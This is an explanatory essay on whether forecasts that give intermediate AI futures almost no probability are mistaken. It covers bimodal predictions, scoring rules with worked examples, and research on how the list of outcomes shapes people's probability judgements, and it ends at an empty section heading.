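# Whether dismissing intermediate AI outcomes is a forecasting error

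## The claim that only extreme AI futures are plausible

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect society about as much as the internet or the smartphone did. Others expect it to end human civilisation or remake it beyond recognition. Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes ASI as more capable than large organisations of humans. One group of forecasters holds that the future lies at one extreme or another, and that the outcomes in between deserve almost no probability.

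In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (March 2026), Michael Dickens told animal welfare advocates that "only two futures are plausible". In one, AI progress slows because it hits a natural limit or civilisation chooses to stop. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds, molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes. Dickens thought it implausible that transformative AI would arrive and factory farming would carry on, because AGI would replace human judgement everywhere, not just speed up research. In the same month, the AI risk researcher Malcolm Murray wrote that AI forecasting is "losing the middle".

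In the comments under the post, Dickens conceded that AGI might not come soon and that planning for worlds without it has value. Dickens said the post was aimed at the belief that AI will transform technology while the rest of society stays as it is. Rejecting that belief is a narrower claim than the post's opening line, and Dickens gave no probability for either. A reader who writes as titotal replied by analogy that a person in 1965 would have struggled to imagine a future with immensely powerful computers in every pocket and no human travel beyond the Moon.

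In the undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre takes the opposite position. The essay starts from a story common on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated AI risk. In that story, somebody soon builds an enormously powerful AI. If its builders have solved the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend), the result is close to utopia, and if they have not, everyone dies. This gives a bimodal, or two-peaked, forecast of how valuable the future will be, with most of the probability on two opposite extremes and little between them. Lovre calls the story extremely simplified and does not attribute it to any particular thinker.

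Lovre's own graph spreads across the range, because Lovre expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties, as the present is. The essay gives four reasons in short form:

- Weaker AIs will already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any AI could disempower humanity.
- Ability is uneven, so an AI could be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else.
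- Alignment may prove fairly easy, but humanity will probably not use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals.
- People will find it easier to trade with AIs than many writers suppose.

These are statements of opinion, and Lovre presents them as a "quick and dirty list".

### What counts as intermediate

An intermediate outcome here means a future, at a stated date, in which AI has changed society a great deal but has neither stalled near today's level nor remade or ended civilisation. This definition concerns AI's effect on society, but a future can also be intermediate in other respects, and much confusion comes from switching between them. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) describes the same difficulty with the phrase "medium-term AI" and lists six ways in which AI could be medium-term: calendar time, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency.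 AI can be medium-term in one of these ways but not in another. Baum's example was the B-52 bomber, which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s and which might still carry AI software from around 2020 when it retires.

For judging outcomes, four scales do most of the work.

| Scale | One end | In between | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Models stay about as able as they are now | Models match people at much or most intellectual work | Systems outperform large organisations of people |
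| Speed of change | Little changes over decades | Large changes arrive over years or decades | Society transforms within months |
| Effect on society | Life and institutions stay much as they are | Work and politics change greatly, while states, markets and laws remain recognisable | AI remakes or ends civilisation |
| Value of the result | Close to worthless, or worse | Much of the possible good achieved and much of it lost | Nearly as good as things could feasibly get |

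Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, uses gambles to define a unit for the last scale. If a coin toss between eutopia, the essay's term for a near-best future, and early extinction is better than having some other future F for certain, then eutopia is more than twice as good as F. On that measure, the essay calls a future "near-best" if it reaches at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and "mostly-great" if it reaches at least 50%.

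A complete stall in AI capability is an extreme outcome, but it could still lead to an intermediate amount of social change. Genewein and colleagues describe a future in which the best AI models never get any better, while hardware and algorithms still improve. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their examples of such jobs include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They argue that if almost anyone could buy such work for a few dollars, it would affect job markets, education and politics. They call this Cognitive Industrialization.

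The case also shows that Dickens defines one future, a slowdown in AI progress, on the capability scale and the other, a radically strange world, mostly on the social scale. A world where AI is cheap and widespread but no longer improving fits the first future, yet it is an intermediate outcome by the definition above. Someone could therefore agree with Dickens's headline and still give intermediate outcomes a good deal of probability, if they think a slowdown is likely enough.

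Writers also disagree about which outcomes count as intermediate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. People in the "dominance doctrine" camp expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those in the "extinction doctrine" camp expect humanity to lose control and either die out or lose its power permanently. Those in the "replacement doctrine" camp expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks without fundamentally reshaping or ending civilisation, which corresponds closely to an intermediate outcome. Some of them expect machines to do nearly all paid work while humans live on as owners and consumers. Dickens considered a similar situation, in which an AI no smarter than a 99th-percentile human puts nearly everyone out of work, and concluded that the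 existing political and economic order would in all likelihood cease to exist. The two works agree on the amount of automation but disagree on whether a recognisable society could survive it, so a forecast of automation alone does not settle whether the outcome is intermediate.

Dickens and Lovre are largely answering different questions. Dickens's two futures differ in how much AI changes the world, and the strange one could turn out well or badly. Lovre's two peaks concern how good the future is. *No Easy Eutopia* describes futures with great wealth and advanced technology that still fall far short of what was possible, for instance because society treats vast numbers of digital minds as property. A reader convinced by that essay could accept both Dickens's prediction of a radically strange world and Lovre's spread of value across futures.

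### Why the forecast needs a date

Fernando Borretti (2026) argued in *Futurism Is Always Extreme* that rigorous thinking about the far future can only lead to extremes. In Borretti's view, running a model of the world forward until nothing further changes leaves only two stable states, "heaven and hell". The first is uploaded minds and galaxies full of machinery, and the second is a crash to nothing. But Borretti also noted that a rough model, such as the observation that computers are getting smarter faster than people are, can give the order of the stages without giving their dates. A person could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect an intermediate outcome in 2040.

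A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let M be the date by which AI has changed society a great deal, and let X be the date, at or after M, by which AI has remade or ended civilisation. X may never come. If neither change reverses, then for any date T:

P(intermediate at T) = P(M ≤ T) − P(X ≤ T)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance of great social change by 2035 and a 25% chance that civilisation will have been remade or ended by then. That leaves a 60% chance of a middle outcome in 2035, with great change but civilisation neither remade nor ended. If the figures for 2070 are 95% and 85%, the chance of a middle outcome falls to 10%. A forecaster can consistently hold both estimates, so the claim that middle outcomes are implausible has no definite meaning unless it specifies a year.

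Part of the disagreement is about how long the intermediate period will last. Dickens accepts that there will be a transition between now and AGI, but calls it "probably short". Under the formula, someone who expects M and X to fall close together will give the middle little probability at most dates, however uncertain they are about when M will come.

### Graded belief and graded outcomes

People who object to extreme forecasts often conflate two complaints, that the forecaster is too sure and that the forecaster has considered too few outcomes. The first calls for graded belief, which means holding a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The second calls for graded outcomes, an ordered list of possible results with several levels between the extremes. Someone who gives 50% to extinction and 50% to utopia has graded beliefs and could hardly be less certain which of the two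 will happen, but gives no probability to any outcome in between.

The phrase "all-or-nothing prediction" can describe either of two faulty forecasts, one that treats a single outcome as certain or one that leaves only extreme outcomes open. Some public statements come close to each. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, including one of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that at a public event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Both probabilities are moderate, but they add up to 100% and leave no probability for anything in between. It would be unfair to read much into this, since Amodei was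 speaking at an event and answering a question about p(doom), a term he said he hated.

Most p(doom) figures give even less information about intermediate outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but the remaining 80–90% could be all utopias, all intermediate outcomes, or any mixture of the two. Axios noted that people also define "doom" differently, with some meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

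Conversely, someone could list ten possible outcomes and then declare one of the middle ones certain. For example, a person certain that AI will be a normal technology would be as overconfident as someone certain that it will cause extinction.

Evidence that forecasters are overconfident does not by itself show that middle outcomes are likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to extinction and 5% to utopia, then learns that people who claim 95% confidence on hard questions are right only 70% of the time. It would be reasonable to cut the 95% to 70%. But this track record doesn't determine where the other 25 percentage points should go, and the forecaster could move them all to utopia.

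Uncertainty about which theory of the future is correct makes intermediate outcomes more probable only if at least one theory that gives them substantial probability deserves serious weight. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a thesis it calls Dichotomy, on which the value of the future is very strongly two-peaked whatever anyone does. One of its arguments against the thesis is that a person who is unsure whether it holds should average over the possibilities, and the average of a two-peaked distribution and a spread-out one is not two-peaked. As an illustration, if a forecaster gives 80% to a theory on which intermediate outcomes have a 2% probability and 20% to a theory on which they have a 60% probability, their combined probability is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 13.6%. That is almost seven times their probability under the favoured theory alone. If every theory the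 forecaster takes seriously has two peaks at the same extremes, being unsure which one is correct does not add a peak or spread probability between them.

Forethought adds a complication that applies only to the value scale, since comparing effects on society needs no moral theory. If the best futures are vastly better on the two-peaked theory than on its rival, then the rival's middling futures all fall near zero when both theories are put on one scale, and the average still has two peaks. Forethought considers this reply weak, for example where the two-peaked theory depends on an upper limit to value.

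### The question in exact terms

Forecasting tournaments bear on whether forecasters treat intermediate outcomes properly. In a tournament, many people give probabilities on the same dated questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A superforecaster is someone picked out for top accuracy in past tournaments. *Forecasting Our World in Data* reports on a tournament that grew out of a 2022 grant to the forecasting platform Metaculus, which published the report. Participants predicted 30 measures of human progress over the coming century, so the final scores are a long way off.

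Forecasting tournaments train people to assign probabilities, but only to the outcomes the organisers list. Scenario planning widens the range of outcomes, often without giving any of them a probability. Planners write several detailed accounts of how the future could go and use them to think through decisions. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) applies one well-known set of four scenarios, by the futurist Jim Dator, to AI: continued growth, collapse, discipline in the face of scarcity, and a transformation of values.

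The question is whether some forecasters give intermediate outcomes a lower probability than the evidence available at the time justifies. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguished forecasts that turn out wrong from forecasts that were already unreasonable when they were made. An outcome with a well-founded probability of 5% should still happen about one time in twenty, so an intermediate future could arrive even if a forecaster was right to think it unlikely. A forecaster could also correctly predict an extreme future for bad reasons.

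The same test applies to people who favour intermediate outcomes, which are not a neutral assumption. Dickens conceded in a footnote that someone deeply uncertain about politics after AGI may reasonably decline to forecast it, "but predicting that governments and institutions won't change is still a prediction".

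## How to score a forecast that leaves out the middle

A single outcome cannot show that a forecaster's probability was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, gives the example of a match that the home team wins. One forecaster had given the home win 100%, and another had given it 90% and a draw 10%. The first looks better after the match, but if a draw really did have a 10% chance, the second had the right probabilities and the first was lucky.

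Somebody who says that no intermediate future is possible gives it a probability of exactly zero. One occurrence would refute that forecast, but it would not refute a forecast of 2%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recommends Cromwell's rule, which is never to give anything a probability of 0 or 1.

With many forecasts, comparison becomes possible. Let p be the true probability of an event and q the probability that a forecaster states, and let the score be the squared gap between q and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Then:

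expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and is the same for every forecaster. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that differences between forecasters' scores therefore show, in the long run, who is closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody ever learns them.

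Telling skill from luck can take a long time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, says it requires around 100 separate questions, which took that project nine months. Luck still matters after 100 questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) points out that saying 60% or 40% when the truth is 50% helps as often as it hurts, and by almost as much, since the squared-gap score either improves by 0.09 or worsens by 0.11. Over 100 such questions, a forecaster who is ten points out every time still has about a 14% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities.

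Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the favourite an 89% chance of winning. It took 28 years of elections for that forecaster to score reliably better than a pundit tossing a coin, and 2,588 years to score reliably better than a rival who says 85%. Asking about every state separately adds little, because a forecaster who is wrong about one state tends to be wrong about others for the same reason. If errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, no number of questions about a single election gives more information than two independent questions would. A hundred questions about AI in 2030 would probably have the same problem, since many of the answers depend on how fast the same few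 models improve.

### Three formulas

All three scores below are penalties, so lower is better. Suppose there are r possible outcomes with stated probabilities p₁ to pᵣ, and let oᵢ be 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the rest.

The oldest comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed adding up the squared gaps over all the outcomes and averaging over occasions. For a single occasion:

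Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Brier's score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in something that did not happen. With two outcomes, it is twice the squared gap used above. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability of the outcome that happened, here outcome k:

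logarithmic score = −ln pₖ

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative natural log of the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 50% gets a penalty of 0.69, one who gave it 1% gets 4.61, and one who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty. MacKay compares the last case to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong result and has nothing left to bet.

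Neither formula takes account of order. If superintelligence arrives, a forecaster who was certain of a stall and one who was certain of something just short of superintelligence get the same score. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969 in a note that *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014) credits as the origin of a major tool in forecasting, treats them differently. It first turns the probabilities into running totals, Pᵢ = p₁ + … + pᵢ, does the same for the outcome, Oᵢ = o₁ + … + oᵢ, and then adds up the squared gaps between the two:

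ranked probability score = Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)², for i from 1 to r − 1

On a five-level scale, the forecaster who was certain of a stall now scores 4, and the one who missed by one level scores 1. Some users divide the sum by r − 1, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does. Doing so here would divide every ranked score below by four without changing any comparison.

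### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than they get by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the ranked score for ordered outcomes are strictly proper.

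A reasonable-looking score can easily fail the test. Suppose a tournament scores each forecaster by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance would average 0.52 by saying so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery give this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that isn't proper. It rewards forecasters for treating one outcome as certain.

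Prizes can spoil a good score in the same way. MacKay notes that if only the winner gets anything, people in second or third place near the end of a tournament will start stating bolder probabilities than they believe, because an honest forecast would leave them where they are. A commentator who hopes to be remembered for one spectacular call has a similar incentive.

Propriety matters even when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster, as when someone grades published AI forecasts years later. Brocker and Smith, writing about weather forecasts, argue that only proper scores evaluate probabilities consistently. But using a proper score does not guarantee that a forecast is good. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality. Someone with no idea what AI will do can honestly give each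 of five outcomes 20%, but will score worse on average than someone who knows more.

Good calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies (events given 70% happen about 70% of the time), doesn't guarantee a good score either. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but scored far worse than the real forecasters, who could to some extent tell wet periods from dry ones. Neither caution nor extreme confidence would have earned a good score by itself. Brier warned that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

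### Two forecasts over five outcomes

AI outcomes can be divided into five levels, ordered by how much AI has changed society by a stated date. Forecast A peaks at the lowest and highest levels, while Forecast B puts most of its probability on the three levels between them.

| Level | State of society | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stall: AI stays near today's level | 0.45 | 0.10 |
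| 2 | AI changes many jobs but little else | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | AI changes work and politics greatly; states, markets and laws remain recognisable | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 4 | AI does nearly all work and runs many institutions | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Superintelligence remakes or ends civilisation | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Suppose level 3 happens. The running totals for the outcome are then 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the four cut-offs between levels. A's totals are 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55, so its ranked score is 0.45² + 0.49² + 0.49² + 0.45², or 0.885. B's are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, so its score is 0.20. The same calculation gives the scores for the other outcomes.

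| What happens | Brier: A | Brier: B | Logarithmic: A | Logarithmic: B | Ranked: A | Ranked: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 5 | 0.509 | 1.060 | 0.799 | 2.303 | 1.005 | 1.400 |
| Level 2 or 4 | 1.329 | 0.860 | 3.219 | 1.609 | 0.905 | 0.600 |
| Level 3 | 1.369 | 0.460 | 3.912 | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.200 |

B scores better than A if any of the three inner levels happens, and worse if either extreme does, so which has the better expected score depends on the true probabilities of those outcomes. For simplicity, suppose that only level 3 and the two extremes can happen, and let m be the true probability of level 3. Under the ranked score, B does better than A by 0.685 if level 3 happens and worse by 0.395 if it does not. B therefore has the better expected score when m is above 0.395 / (0.685 + 0.395), or about 37%. The threshold is 38% under the Brier score and 33% under the logarithmic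 score.

Suppose forecaster A gives intermediate outcomes a 2% chance and forecaster B gives them 40%. If the true figure were 10%, A would have understated the middle by a factor of five but would still have the better forecast, because 2% is 8 percentage points too low while 40% is 30 points too high. Showing that a two-peaked forecast neglects the middle is therefore not enough to vindicate a particular forecast centred there.

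Proper scores do not inherently favor either shape. If A's two-peaked probabilities are the true ones, A's expected ranked score is 0.995 and B's is 1.312, where lower is better. If B's are the true ones, A's expected score is 0.917 and B's is 0.600. The gap is 0.317 in both cases, so this rule penalizes a forecaster equally for wrongly including the middle and for wrongly leaving it out. The logarithmic score is slightly less symmetrical. Reporting A when B is true worsens the expected score by 1.54, while the opposite mistake worsens it by 1.17, because the score heavily penalizes giving very little probability to something that then happens.

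scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide to forecasting software, warns that the ranking of competing forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. People disagree about whether rules should give credit for near misses. Gneiting and Raftery think such credit seems particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks. In *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* (2009), Jose, Nau and Winkler constructed families of strictly proper rules that give this credit and can also measure a forecast against a baseline.

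Wheatcroft argues against the ranked score, at least for football. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, the home side wins, and a forecast that gave the home win 57% gets a better ranked score than one that gave it 60%, because the first put more of its remaining probability on a draw. Wheatcroft also built pairs of true and slightly wrong forecasts from the betting odds on 39,343 matches. The logarithmic score identified the true forecast most efficiently, and the ranked score did worst when the two forecasts were close together.

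In the five-level example, A gets a better ranked score when level 3 happens (0.885) than when one of the extremes it favoured does (1.005). This is because both of A's peaks are two levels from the middle, whereas if one extreme happens, the other peak is four levels away. The rule is still proper, since forecasters compete on the same outcome, but the ranked score is poor at detecting a neglected middle. If A had given level 3 only 0.2%, moving the rest to the extremes, and level 3 then happened, the ranked score would rise only from 0.885 to 0.919, while the logarithmic score would go from 3.91 to 6.21. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for a dispute about whether the middle is unlikely or nearly impossible. The ranked score is suited to measuring how far from the actual outcome a forecaster placed their probability.

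### Averages that describe a world nobody expects

Forecasters often publish a single number instead of a full set of probabilities, but a single number represents a two-peaked forecast poorly. Malcolm Murray gives the example of a forecast that AI will bring economic growth of either 2% or 15% a year. The average is about 8% (8.5% with even odds), which is neither of the expected outcomes. Over ten years, an economy would grow by about a fifth at 2% and to four times its size at 15%. At 8.5% it would slightly more than double, which someone who holds the two-peaked forecast is confident will not happen.

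The median, which has half the probability on each side, is not much safer. If the two peaks are equally likely, any rate between 2% and 15% is a median, and the usual convention of taking the midpoint gives 8.5% again. Shifting one percentage point of probability from one peak to the other moves the median to 2% or 15%.

If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, forecasts A and B both have a mean and median of 3, even though the chance of level 3 is 2% in A and 40% in B. A reader who saw only the mean and median might mistake A for a moderate forecast.

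Some scoring methods reward forecasters for naming a middle outcome they don't expect. If organisers ask for one growth rate and grade it by its squared distance from the truth, someone who gives even odds to 2% and 15% should answer 8.5%. The expected penalty is then 42.25, against 84.5 for answering 2% or 15%. Gneiting and Raftery describe improper scores with the same defect, where a forecaster does best by reporting only the mean of their distribution.

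Groups have the same problem, and averaging their members' probabilities partly remedies it. Suppose half of a panel is certain of level 1 and half is certain of level 5. Averaging their chosen levels gives 3. Averaging their probabilities for each level gives 50% for each extreme and nothing for the middle, which fairly represents what the panel believes. MacKay explains that, under the usual proper scores, a forecast made by averaging probabilities also does better than its members do on average. Pooling A and B gives level 3 a probability of 21%. If level 3 happens, the pooled forecast has a ranked score of 0.463, which is better than the 0.543 that A and B average. If an extreme happens, the figures are 1.123 and 1.203. The gain is 0.08 in both cases, so it comes from combining two opinions and not from moving toward the centre.

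### Questions asked once about a distant date

Scoring relies on repeated forecasts, but the state of society in 2070 is a single case. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compute a score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the area as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. A good record on one-year questions is some evidence about a forecaster's judgement, but it doesn't test whether that judgement extends to the end of the century.

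In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute that divides accurate forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The rationale is that forecasters can best predict what other careful people will say by working out a careful answer themselves. In a randomised experiment on questions that did have answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those graded with a proper score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no accuracy incentive.

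It is less clear whether the result carries over to questions that nobody can check. The paper gives an example in which three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize if they agree. They can all win by doing serious research and answering 500 million, or by doing none and answering zero. The paper's remedy is to make sure the participants know that at least one of them will always do the research. The paper also says that people may misreport their beliefs if they expect the others to be biased, and that using forecasters with strong records should reduce this problem. But those records come mostly from ordinary questions, and if both groups share a mistaken assumption about AI, the method rewards them for sharing it.

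Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast could come true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The five levels above are no more precise. Two fair-minded judges could disagree about whether the same society is at level 3 or level 4, and B's ranked score would be 0.20 according to one and 0.60 according to the other.

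## How the list of outcomes changes the probabilities

A forecaster has to divide the future into categories before assigning probabilities. The choice of categories, called the partition, affects the result. Psychologists have found that people spread probability over whatever categories they see, so they give intermediate outcomes too little probability when the list has only extremes and too much when it has many intermediate levels.

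### Describing an outcome in more detail

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

In support theory, the probability people give an outcome depends on how much support they can find for its description and for the alternative. Spelling out what a description covers, which the theory calls unpacking, brings more support to mind. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though these are the same event. Unpacking the alternative to an outcome lowers the probability people give that outcome.

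People might have taken the extra detail as a hint from the researcher, so Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Karmarkar (2022) lists other fields where unpacking raised estimates, including patients' survival, financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. Describing seven ways AI could kill everyone will probably lead people to give higher estimates of extinction than just asking about extinction would. Describing half-automated societies in detail should likewise raise estimates of intermediate outcomes. An experiment by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect with scenarios.

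The formula is only approximate. It implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

### The pull towards equal shares

Giving an outcome its own line on the list also affects how much probability people assign to it. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a 1978 experiment in which people judged why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the list, the probability of those causes should have moved to "all other causes". Only part of it did, and the rest went to the causes still listed. Adding an "other" box to a list of doom and utopia would therefore probably not restore all the probability that the missing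 outcomes should have.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. To separate this bias from the effect of unpacking a category into named examples, they asked how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question did not raise the estimate, but asking for a separate probability for each school did.

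Even the wording of a question can suggest how to divide up the outcomes. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. The median answer was 30%. When the researchers asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes, yes or no, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

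In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. The Sunday medians were 24% and 15%. They also asked how likely it was that the warmest day would be a weekday, which is 71% if all seven days are equally likely. Wording that pointed to the separate days raised the median from 60% to 71%, so such wording does not always lower estimates. Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments. Ding and Feldman found no reliable effect on a question about which of 30 stocks would rise most, or on a choice between $10 for certain and a $50 bet on one of those stocks.

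The way outcomes are listed also affects experts' probabilities, though less than other people's. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement, how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one above it, and their median probability for more than 1,000 members was 12%. The others saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it, and their median was 27%.

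In another study, business students gave probabilities for where two stock indexes would end the year. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when one of the four ranges covered those values and 75% when three did, exactly what equal division among the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%.

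The effect also persists when people have money at stake. Sonnemann and colleagues found it in prediction markets on basketball and World Cup football (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, 2013).

Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the person's own belief and the equal share. In its simplest form:

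stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

In the results above, raising the equal share from 20% to 80% raised the decision analysts' median answer by 15 points, so their weight w is 15/60, or 0.25. It is 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta. These figures are rough because each compares medians from two groups of people. AI forecasters know far more about AI than the students knew about Jakarta, but nobody has observed a society with AGI, so it is hard to say what w would be for them.

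### What the list does to AI forecasts

The table shows what equal shares alone would give the middle.

| List | Outcomes | Share for the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | AI stalls; superintelligence remakes or ends civilisation | 0% |
| Three outcomes | The same two, plus one intermediate outcome | 33% |
| Five outcomes | The same two, plus three intermediate levels | 60% |
| Five outcomes, with the extremes split | Stall from technical limits; stall by treaty; one intermediate outcome; good superintelligence; catastrophic superintelligence | 20% |

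The last two lists are the same length, but the middle outcomes get three times as much probability in one as in the other. Anyone who designs a list can therefore favour the extremes or the middle without saying anything false, which matters for the outcome scales used in AI surveys.

Suppose a forecaster believes the middle has a 10% chance and puts the decision analysts' weight of 0.25 on an even split across the listed outcomes. The forecaster would state a probability of about 16% on the three-outcome list and 22.5% on the list with three intermediate levels. Someone who believes the middle has a 60% chance would be pulled down instead, to about 53% on the three-outcome list. A two-outcome list omits the middle, so the middle gets no probability whatever the forecaster believes.

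A commenter called Hodz raised this kind of objection under Dickens's post, which claims that only two futures are plausible. Hodz agreed that there were technically only two possible futures, but only because the first, in which AI progress slows, "covers far too many possible outcomes". In Hodz's example, AI replaces every programmer and becomes a standard assistant in mathematics, but never learns to do investigative journalism, laboratory work or personal care. AI would have transformed society without becoming generally intelligent. If a reader gives Dickens's two futures 50% each and thinks that 60% of the slowdowns would look like this, then the reader is giving a 30% probability to this middle outcome, which the two-future list doesn't show separately.

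Forecasters who start from ignorance still face the problem, because they need a list of outcomes before they can treat them all as equally likely. For example, the outcome could be how many of 8 billion people are alive after superintelligence arrives.

- If the list is "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", extinction gets 50%.
- If every number from zero to 8 billion is equally likely, extinction gets about one in 8 billion, and there is an 80% chance that between a tenth and nine-tenths of people survive.
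- If each person independently has an even chance of survival, it is almost certain that very nearly half of humanity survives.

All three start from a claim of ignorance, yet their probabilities for extinction and partial survival differ greatly, and none of them is evidence about AI.

The choice of scale can make people's answers look split into two camps. Suppose researchers ask many people for their probability of extinction, p, and convert each answer into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6. Suppose the converted answers form a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5. If the researchers then group the original answers into five equal bands of probability, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, the bands contain 39%, 8%, 6%, 8% and 39% of the answers. That looks like two opposed groups, though the bell curve has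 one peak. The end bands are so full because each covers an unlimited stretch of the log-odds scale. With a standard deviation of 1, the central band would contain the most answers.

A two-peaked chart of p(doom) answers could therefore come from one population with very wide disagreement. The people at either end would still hold extreme views.

### Assuming the truth lies in between

A reader who notices that a list has left out the middle may conclude that the truth must lie there. This is the argument to moderation, the fallacy of treating a position as correct because it falls between two others. The midpoint depends on which positions count as the extremes. Between "AI will matter as much as the spreadsheet" and "AI will matter as much as electricity", the midpoint is a fairly modest technology. If the first claim is replaced with "AI will end biological life", the midpoint becomes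 far more dramatic, even though nothing about AI has changed.

The habit of expecting a middle outcome when people disagree has a sensible origin. If two people measure a table and get 190 and 210 centimetres, 200 is a good guess, because their errors probably partly cancel. But if one engineer expects a bridge to hold and another expects it to collapse, their disagreement is no reason to expect a partial collapse. Averaging makes sense for some questions about AI, such as how fast computing costs will fall, but whether AI escapes human control may be more like whether the bridge holds.

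### Multiplying many stages

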